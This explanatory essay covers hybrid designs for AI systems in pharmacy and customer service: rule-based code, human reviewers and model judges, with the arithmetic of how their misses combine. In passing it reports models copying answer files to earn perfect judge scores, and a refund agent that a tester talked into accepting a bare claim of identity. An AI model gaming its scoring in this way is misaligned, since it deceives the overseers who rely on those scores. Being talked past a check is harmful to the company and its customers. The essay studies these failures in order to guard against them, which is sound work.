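The best field evidence comes from a system that helps write patients' medicine directions. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at Amazon Pharmacy. Doctors' directions often arrive in shorthand or leave something out. For example, "500 mg before procedure" doesn't tell the patient how many tablets to take. A technician retypes each direction in standard wording, and a pharmacist checks it. Mistakes can be fatal, such as typing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" for methotrexate.

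The system, called MEDIC, suggests the wording to the technician:

1. Hundreds of rules clean up the doctor's text and expand abbreviations.
2. A small language model labels the parts of the direction, which are the verb ("take"), dose ("one tablet"), route ("by mouth"), frequency ("once daily") and any extra information ("for pain").
3. Code fills in certain missing parts from a catalogue of medicines and puts all the parts in a fixed order to form a sentence.
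4. Code withholds the suggestion if a part conflicts with the catalogue, if a part has more than one value, if there is a dose but no verb, if the frequency is missing, or if a tablet or capsule has no dose.

DistilBERT, the model in the second step, only labels text, so it can't make up a sentence. It can still mislabel a word, so the code checks its output against the catalogue. For example, the catalogue lists "take" as the verb for a tablet, so the code stops if the model returns "apply".

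Technicians can accept a suggestion, edit it or write their own. As they type, MEDIC compares their wording with the doctor's, part by part, and warns them of mismatches, such as two tablets where the doctor wrote one. A pharmacist then reviews the direction and sends any error back for correction. Pharmacists use the term "near miss" for an error caught before it reaches the patient. If a technician rejects a suggestion or changes it substantially, the case joins a queue for specialists, who review it to correct the catalogue and the training data.

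When Amazon Pharmacy replaced its previous system with MEDIC for a trial period, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). Technicians adopted suggestions 28.5% more often and edited the adopted ones 44.3% less. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. The previous system already combined rules with machine learning, so the figures don't measure the benefit over working without software.

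Near misses are also an imperfect measure because they include only errors that pharmacists catch. If pharmacists trusted MEDIC's tidy sentences and read them less closely, near misses would fall even if errors did not. Pais and colleagues don't report how many errors reached patients.

An earlier test on 1,200 past prescriptions helps to show where the benefit came from. The researchers compared MEDIC with T5, a model they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of doctors' directions and verified versions, which wrote each direction freely. Overall, T5's suggestions contained 1.51 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC's, but MEDIC had withheld its suggestion in about a fifth of the cases. In the cases where MEDIC did make a suggestion, T5 had only 0.58 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC. These ratios imply that roughly 60% of T5's potential near misses fell in the fifth of cases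 that MEDIC had declined, where T5's confidence scores were misleadingly high.

So MEDIC's advantage in this test came from refusing difficult cases. Having code assemble the sentence didn't produce fewer errors than letting a well-trained model write it. The figures suggest that T5 would have done best of all if MEDIC's rules had decided when it could make a suggestion. The test also favors MEDIC somewhat, because it counts a withheld suggestion as error-free, although a technician then has to type the direction and may get it wrong. In the cases MEDIC answered, the difference between the two systems in dose or frequency errors, which tend to be the most dangerous, could be due to chance.

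MEDIC's warnings to technicians flagged 95.1% of 795 past near misses. All 795 contained errors, so this test couldn't measure false alarms. Pais and colleagues say live performance differed from the 95.1%, partly because of unpredictable human behaviour and poor data, but they give no live figure.

A general-purpose model, Claude 2.1, produced 4.38 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC, and in one case added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime. Claude 2.1 dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. According to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), language models still fall short of pharmacists' expertise. It also cites a trial by Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), reported in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, where a model and a human reviewer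 together detected more medication errors than either did alone. These results concern checking prescriptions, so they support MEDIC's warnings more than its way of writing directions.

*SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer medical system that gives code a larger part. A language model only picks out the symptoms in a patient's description, and code ranks the possible diagnoses from an expert-maintained list. On 42 written cases in child neurology, the diagnosis that four specialists had agreed on ranked first in 71% of cases and among the top five in 88%. The code can't suggest a disease missing from the list, and in at least one case it classified a normal pattern as a disease. The researchers didn't test a model that made the diagnosis by itself, so the results don't show whether splitting the work this way improved accuracy.

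### Why Salesforce added scripts to its agents

Salesforce, which sells customer service software, first let language models make most of the decisions in its AI agents and later moved many of those decisions into code. Most public information about this change comes from Salesforce itself. Because the company sells the fix, its accounts of what went wrong are probably more reliable than its accounts of success.

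In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui describes a test in which a Salesforce engineer told a refund agent about "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this claim as proof of identity and prepared to pay, though the engineer had used no technical trick.

Other problems appeared when instructions grew longer or conversations went off topic. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui describes an agent that is helping a home builder's customer fill in a form and can lose track of it when the customer asks about the weather in Austin. A trade commentary, *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, reports that the company Vivint found its agent wasn't sending satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions. It adds that models began to skip steps when customers gave them more than eight instructions.

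Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents* says agents follow instructions 95% of the time and calls the remaining 5% a "dealbreaker" for tasks such as order returns. It doesn't explain how the company measured this. At that rate, an agent given eight independent instructions would follow all of them only 66% of the time.

Salesforce addresses this with Agent Script, a language in which a company writes some steps as code and others as instructions to a model. In a bank transfer example from Salesforce's technical guide, the script collects the two accounts and the amount, checks that they are valid and compares the amount with a limit. The software leaves the transfer tool off the model's list of available tools until these checks pass. The model therefore cannot call the tool early, whereas a guard blocks a forbidden call after the model has tried to make it. In the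 refund test, the script would wait for a verification function to return "success", regardless of how the customer described the email address.

The model still handles the conversation around the rule. If the amount is over the limit, it offers the customer a smaller transfer, several transfers or a call to support. (A bank that wanted to limit the total would need another rule, because the customer could otherwise get around the limit by splitting the payment.)

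The guide also describes new problems. If the condition for a tool stays true after the model has used it, the model may call the tool repeatedly. Certain settings end a turn early and skip the checks that a developer placed after the model's reply. If the developer lets the model set the variable that records whether a check has passed, the model is making the decision again.

Salesforce cites results from Datasite, whose agent handled a little over 60% of cases without staff before it had a script and an average of 82% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison comes from only one Salesforce customer. Datasite's customers also gave the agent an average rating of 4.8 out of 5, but like HSBC's claim about its chatbot, neither result shows whether the answers were right.

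Some reporters thought the change showed that Salesforce had lost confidence in language models. A company executive had been quoted as having trusted them more a year earlier. Morgan reports the company's denial in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* Madhav Thattai, who runs operations for its AI business, said that models remained essential for conversation but became less consistent as procedures grew more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or health care.

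### What fixed procedures cost

Somebody has to write the procedures and keep them up to date. *ADL* (2025) points out that Rasa's system requires developers to define every procedure, reply and conversation state. The number of cases also grows quickly. If a refund depends on who cancelled, whether 24 hours have passed, which of three fare types the customer bought and whether they paid by card or voucher, there are 24 combinations. One more yes-or-no condition makes 48. A programmer doesn't need a separate rule for each combination, but does need to know that the rules give the right answer in all of them.

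Fixed procedures can also bring back the frustrations of telephone menus and older chatbots, where customers had to fit their problem into the company's categories. A language model helps because it can interpret "I lost my wallet" and handle a correction halfway through the conversation, but it can't supply a procedure that nobody has written. Suppose the airline moves a flight by six hours and the customer wants to travel a day later with a friend on another booking. If the software offers only "cancel" and "change date", neither will solve the problem, even if the model interprets the request correctly.

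When no procedure fits a customer's request, the safest option is to pass the customer to an employee, which Rasa's and Salesforce's software both allow. But the model has to recognise when this happens, and a company that judges its chatbot by how few cases reach staff has a reason to make employees hard to reach.

A strict rule can cause problems even when the agent follows it. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes a service agent that recommended competitors' software to the company's customers. Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product, and the agent became useless to people who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. Unlike a refund amount, a helpful recommendation depends on judgement about the customer's question,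 so a general instruction suits it better than a ban.

### Do stronger models still need scripts?

Salesforce expects scripts to become looser as models prove reliable, and some researchers think scripts are already unnecessary. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, compared two ways of giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a procedure. In one, the model had the whole flowchart in its prompt and decided what to do next. In the other, a program called LangGraph gave it one step at a time. The researchers ran 200 simulated conversations per method in each of three fields.

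| Field | Failures with the whole procedure in the prompt | Failures with one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Technical support for Zoom | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

When the model saw only one step at a time, it sometimes repeated questions, and taking a wrong branch early in an insurance claim led to the wrong questions later. A model that sees the whole procedure can take the later steps into account. Including the flowchart in every request made conversations cost about a third more, but the average cost stayed at or below about 22 cents per conversation.

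The experiment challenges fixed rules less than its title suggests, because in the LangGraph version another call to the model chose the next step wherever the procedure branched. The model therefore made the decisions in both versions, and many of the failures came from its wrong choices at the branches. Language models also did the scoring. When GPT-4.1 replaced Claude as the scorer, the full prompt still scored better on task success, accuracy and consistency for the same conversations, but there was little difference in how natural they were rated.

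*Beyond IVR* comes closer to testing code that decides, because its code chose each step based on the result of the last one. When the customer supplied all the necessary information and every tool worked, GPT-4o scored almost the same with this control as with one long prompt (0.873 and 0.871 out of 1). When a tool failed, it scored 0.857 with the control and 0.511 without it. So the code helped mainly when something went wrong, which a company may not see in a demonstration. With or without the control, the model sometimes passed on an example value from a tool's description, such as a credit score of 700 when the customer had given 720. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might handle a failed tool much better without the control.

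Newer models can still gain from outside control. *PolicyGuide* reports that its chart of required steps raised the share of telecom tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent completed on all four attempts from 19% to 61%, and that such charts also worked with agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent kept control of the conversation, and a second model compared its progress with the chart after each customer message. Dennis and colleagues may have reached the opposite conclusion partly because their program broke the conversation into pieces, while *PolicyGuide* left it whole. They also didn't test whether the model succeeded repeatedly at the same task, as *PolicyGuide* did.

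Doing the arithmetic in code would still be worthwhile with a much better model. If 2,000 of the airline's 10,000 daily messages concern refunds, a model that gets 99.9% of the amounts right still sends two wrong ones a day. Correct code sends none and costs almost nothing to run. But a faulty rule that got every refund amount wrong for one day would cause as many errors as that model would in 1,000 days. Rerunning saved tests reduces this risk, and if a fault gets through, the airline can find every affected customer by searching for messages that used the rule.

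Audits are another reason to keep some decisions in code. Salesforce argues that a regulated company must be able to show which process it followed for a given transaction, and that "the agent decided" is not a defensible answer. If code set the refund, the company can show the auditor the rule, the fare and the two times. With a model, it can show the prompt and the reply, but an explanation the model writes afterwards may not give the real reason for the amount. Even when code sets the refund, its log doesn't record why the model chose that booking or procedure, so the airline would have to keep the conversation as well.

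The airline could follow these arguments without scripting the whole conversation. It could give a strong model the full procedure, as Dennis and colleagues recommend, and have the model call a function that returns the refund amount for a booking the customer has confirmed. The model could then handle interruptions and unusual requests without setting the amount.

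## What human review and rule-based checks achieve together

Even if code sets every refund, the model can still misstate a rule or promise a voucher. An airline may therefore want software to check each draft and a person to read whatever passes. Both will miss some errors, but fewer will reach customers if they miss different ones.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose the airline's rules miss 30% of the 200 errors in its 10,000 drafts, and its reviewers miss 40% of the errors they see. Missing only 30% would take much broader rules than record matching alone. The rules would let 60 errors through. If the reviewers miss errors independently of the rules, they miss 40% of those 60, so 24 errors reach customers, or 12% of the original 200 (0.3 × 0.4).

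But the rules stop errors like a wrong fare, which a reviewer with the booking record open would probably notice too. The 60 errors that pass the rules are subtler, such as a vague promise or a policy that doesn't fit the case. If reviewers miss 70% of these, 42 errors reach customers, or 21% of the 200.

The reviewers can be equally good overall in both cases:

| | Number of errors | Reviewers miss, if independent | Reviewers miss, if the subtle errors pass the rules |
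|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the rules catch | 140 | 56 | 38 |
| Errors the rules miss | 60 | 24 | 42 |
| All errors | 200 | 80 | 80 |

A test of the reviewers on all 200 errors would give a miss rate of 40% either way. To predict how many errors get through, the airline needs the conditional miss rate, which is the share that reviewers miss among the errors the rules have already missed:

share sent = P(rules miss) × P(reviewers miss, given that the rules missed)

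Testing one check by itself doesn't measure the second factor. Multiplying two published miss rates assumes that the conditional rate equals the overall one, which is usually too optimistic because some errors are hard for any checker. The share of errors that both checks miss is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between their misses, which is positive when the same errors tend to be hard for both. Here the covariance adds 9 percentage points to the product of 12%, so both checks miss 21% of errors.

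Dependence can also help the airline. If the rules mainly caught errors that reviewers overlook, reviewers might miss only 10% of the other 60, and six would get through. So a company deciding which rule to write next should look at what its reviewers miss, because even a rule that catches many errors adds little if reviewers were already catching them.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers catch obvious errors but miss many subtle ones. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, checked 60 AI-rewritten résumés against lists of what each candidate had done. The review removed all six invented identities, but only 54.5% of the plausible new claims and the same share of cases where the model had dropped a limiting word such as "basic". A rule that compared names with the record would also have caught the invented identities. Takano was the only reviewer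 and didn't combine the review with any other safeguard, so it is unknown what share of errors human review and rule-based checks would both miss.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication directly, but with model judges instead of people as the second check. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block.

| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both should miss, if independent | Both missed |
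|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge together were about as good as two independent checks, while the two judges together were worth only about 1.3 by Yang's measure. The rules match patterns in the text and use no model output, which may be why their mistakes differ from a judge's. But two judges may also fail on the same cases because those cases are hard, and Yang couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

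The result for rules may not carry over to new material. One of Yang's three sets of cases lay outside the rules' usual field, and the rules missed 52.9% of the actions in it. Every check missed most cases in a further set from a third party, and there the rules' misses and a judge's misses were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

Yang also found that a check's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. An extra set of rules reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, but for each group of judges it caught two or three actions that the group had missed.

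### Reviewers who know that a draft has passed

A second kind of dependence arises because the automatic checks can change how closely the reviewer reads. The $420 draft can pass five checks, and an agent who sees five green ticks beside it may read it less closely. Even without the ticks, people tend to look less carefully for things they seldom find, and once the rules have stopped 140 of the 200 wrong drafts, only about 0.6% of the remaining drafts are wrong.

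There is no known direct test of combining human review with rule-based checks on AI-written messages. The closest experiments concern inspectors who work after a machine or another person. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The other half believed that a robot had already inspected the boards, and saw its marks. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average and students working alone found 4.2, so their miss rates were about 34% and 15% respectively.

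The two groups spent about the same time on each picture and looked at about the same share of it, so an airline that timed its reviewers would not have noticed a difference between the groups.

Results for people who check after other people are mixed. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier study of document checking in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In Cymek's own experiments, people searched images for a rare target. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets and single inspectors found 40%. Two independent inspectors would have found about 64%, so there was no sign of slacking. When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent less time per image than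 first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9), but they didn't find reliably fewer targets than people working alone.

A label can have a similar effect on readers. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), students' accounts suggest that an "expert-verified" label on AI-written study material replaced their own checking. This did no harm as long as the expert had really checked the material, but a label can remain after the checking becomes superficial.

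Models also accept reassuring results from other software too readily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security faults in computer code, with notes from an analysis program. When a note falsely stated that a safeguard was present, the share of real faults the models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced their accuracy, because the models tended to dispute them. Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably help. Having the model verify each note separately, and then showing it which notes were false, recovered 12 points for one model but had a smaller, uncertain effect on another.

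The airline can reduce this problem by showing reviewers facts instead of verdicts. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people missed errors in AI answers when the supporting information also recommended a decision. A reviewer can compare a line such as "cancelled after 30 hours, limit 24" with the draft. If the screen must show which checks a draft has passed, it should also list what no rule has checked, such as whether the reply answers the customer's question.

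### Rules compared with model judges

A model judge can read for meaning, so it can detect errors that no one has written a rule for, but it also tends to raise more false alarms. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) compares model judges with deterministic tests on planning problems that a model had translated into mathematics. The tests caught 47.7% of the planted faults and raised no false alarms. The best judge, which voted five times on each case, caught 93.2% but also flagged 11.7% of the correct translations. At those rates, the airline's rules would catch 95 of its 200 errors, while the judge would catch 186 but also stop about 1,150 correct drafts a day.

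Model judges can be too strict or too lenient. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge flagged 77% of 207 cases as policy violations, while people flagged 20%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research mostly on mathematics, found that model judges lean towards accepting wrong answers. Rule-based checks can also raise false alarms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one because of how the model wrote it.

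Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%. Even that may be more than chance, depending on how often each model is wrong. Two independent judges that were each wrong 10% of the time would share about 5% of their combined errors, while two that were wrong 30% of the time would share about 18%.

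*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) is a field report on systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and the results were scored by an LLM judge, whose scores were final. Most of the work was contract review. Wahi lists eleven ways the scoring failed.

Several of these failures had a mechanical remedy. Some models found files containing the right answers and copied them, which gave a perfect score of 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68%. Wahi removed the access and also planted a test case that no honest answer could pass, so that a perfect score would indicate cheating. In another failure, a rewritten prompt changed the answer format and crashed the scoring program. Code can test for this before anyone uses the prompt. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference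 scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, after four rounds of rewording the scoring guide had achieved nothing.

Wahi lists three failures as unresolved, including a judge that treated a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term and another that rejected a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. There was only a partial remedy for judges that were too lenient, and Wahi hadn't measured its effect. These failures concern meaning and importance, while the mechanical remedies control files, formats and output order.

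Wahi's main principle is that a judge's approval can't override a mechanical rejection. If code finds that the customer cancelled after 30 hours and isn't due $420, the draft stays blocked, however persuasive the judge finds it. The judge can still reject a draft that passes the code. Letting code overrule the judge makes sense for rules that are almost never wrong, but it would be a mistake for the filter that blocks "we can't guarantee a refund" or the record check that rejects every correct $345. Since either check can stop a draft, their false alarms add up. If the rules wrongly stop 1% of correct drafts and the judge 5%, together they stop almost 6%, or about 580 a day. Employees should be able to overrule a bad rule, and the airline should then correct it.

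The two checks together still let bad changes through. In about 50 rounds of rewriting, Wahi's safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and the approving model, and the system found them only by rerunning its tests. One had cut the score on a set of cases from 88.9% to 33.3%. The report covers one family of models on private systems, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

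In the pilot study *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) counted how many corrections each kind of check led to. A small model searched for answers to five difficult questions in 47 runs, under several arrangements. Deterministic checks led to eight of the nine corrections and a model judge led to one. But the deterministic checks had rejected 24 answers or steps and the judge only three, so a third of the rejections led to a correction for both. The checks also came with controls that stopped the model from repeating the same search, and these may explain much of the improvement.

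More importantly for customer messages, none of the runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The small model mostly failed by getting stuck in loops, which code can easily detect. In informal trials with larger models, fluent wrong answers did appear, and the judge rejected some that had passed every deterministic check. Afoud and Wu suggest using a judge during development and writing a rule for each mistake it repeatedly finds. The one problem their judge caught was a placeholder left in an answer, and a rule against it took three lines of code.

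### Which check suits which error

A company shouldn't rely on a model to determine which errors code can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested models on 73 requirements from a working credit system, and every model tended to label too many of them as checkable by code. The table uses the evidence and the six kinds of error from the earlier sections.

| Kind of error | Best-suited check | What still gets through | Does any check catch it well? |
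|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact about the customer's record | Exact matching against the record | A real figure in the wrong role, or a mistake in the record | Yes |
| Wrong statement of policy | Approved wording that the model can't change, or an encoded policy | An invented rule on a subject that nobody has encoded | Only for encoded or approved subjects |
| Right policy, wrongly applied | Code that works out the result from the record | Cases that need discretion or a fact missing from the record | Yes, if the record holds the facts |
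| Unauthorised promise | A guard on payments, and a person or judge who reads for promises | A vague promise, such as "we'll make this right" | No for promises, yes for payments |
| Omission | A list of compulsory items | Anything that nobody thought to list | No |
| Unsuitable tone | A person who has read the customer's message | Whatever a hurried reader overlooks | No |

The $420 draft belongs in the third row, where code does best, so an airline that judged its safeguards by this example would be too confident in its rules. A reply that leaves out the customer's right to a refund after a long delay would be a harder test.

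Tone is in the last row because people are the best available check on it, though no one has shown that they catch most tone problems. The studies of reviewers measured factual and clinical errors. A judge could flag a cheerful reply to a bereaved customer, but an airline would first have to compare the judge's verdicts with its own staff's.

### Measuring the errors that remain

Residual error is the share of errors that still reach customers after every check. A firm can't calculate it from the miss rates of its checks unless it knows how the checks depend on each other, so it has to measure the errors in the messages it sends.

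Tests before launch can't replace human review and rule-based checks. In *Large-Scale Chatbot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), Iglesias, Batra and other researchers at the bank NatWest tested a chatbot on simulated customers built from real conversations. Model judges and human experts assessed the results. The simulations let the bank try the same case with an angry or a confused customer. But they don't give an error rate for live messages, and the simulated customers showed less frustration than real ones unless the researchers made them angry.

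The most direct way to measure what human review and rule-based checks achieve together is to audit a random sample of messages after they are sent. By the rule of three, an auditor who finds no errors in 300 messages can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 4.9% at *p* = 1%. At 10,000 messages a day, a 1% error rate would still mean 100 wrong messages.

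The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who misses 40% of errors can rule out only error rates above about 1.7%. The real share missed is probably higher, because every error in the sample has already got past the rules and a reviewer. If the auditor misses 70%, the limit rises to 3.3%. Audits therefore understate the remaining error rate, and the auditor should have more time and better records than the reviewers had.

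Detecting small differences also requires large samples. To tell whether 24 or 42 errors a day are getting through, the airline would have to audit roughly 5,600 messages. A perfect auditor would expect to find about 13 errors in that sample if the daily number were 24, and about 24 if it were 42.

The airline can plant errors in drafts to measure the share that each check misses. It can also measure the conditional miss rate by running these drafts through its rules first and then counting how many errors reviewers miss in the drafts that pass. Planted errors can't show how many errors the model makes, and they are often easier to spot than real ones. Takano's job advertisements each contained a requirement that the candidate didn't meet. Before the review, 47% of the résumés falsely claimed to meet it, and afterwards 2% did. The reviewer removed almost all of these false claims but only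 about half of the plausible additions the model made on its own. The written review procedure included a comparison with the job requirements, which must have helped. The airline can make its planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes that auditors found in real messages, though these exclude whatever the auditors missed.

Complaints cost nothing to collect and can come from any message, including messages on subjects no rule or audit covers, but they greatly undercount errors. If half of the 42 daily errors cost the customer money, half of those customers notice, and a third of those who notice complain, the airline hears about three or four errors a day. It almost never hears about refunds that are too large. The number of complaints can also fall because the complaint form has become harder to find.

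Reversals, where the company changes an earlier decision, are better evidence of an error than complaints because an employee has looked at the case. But the number of reversals depends on who asks for one and how willing the company is to admit mistakes. A company that rejects every complaint will have no reversals. Complaints and reversals are most useful for finding new kinds of error, which the airline can then add to its rules and planted drafts.
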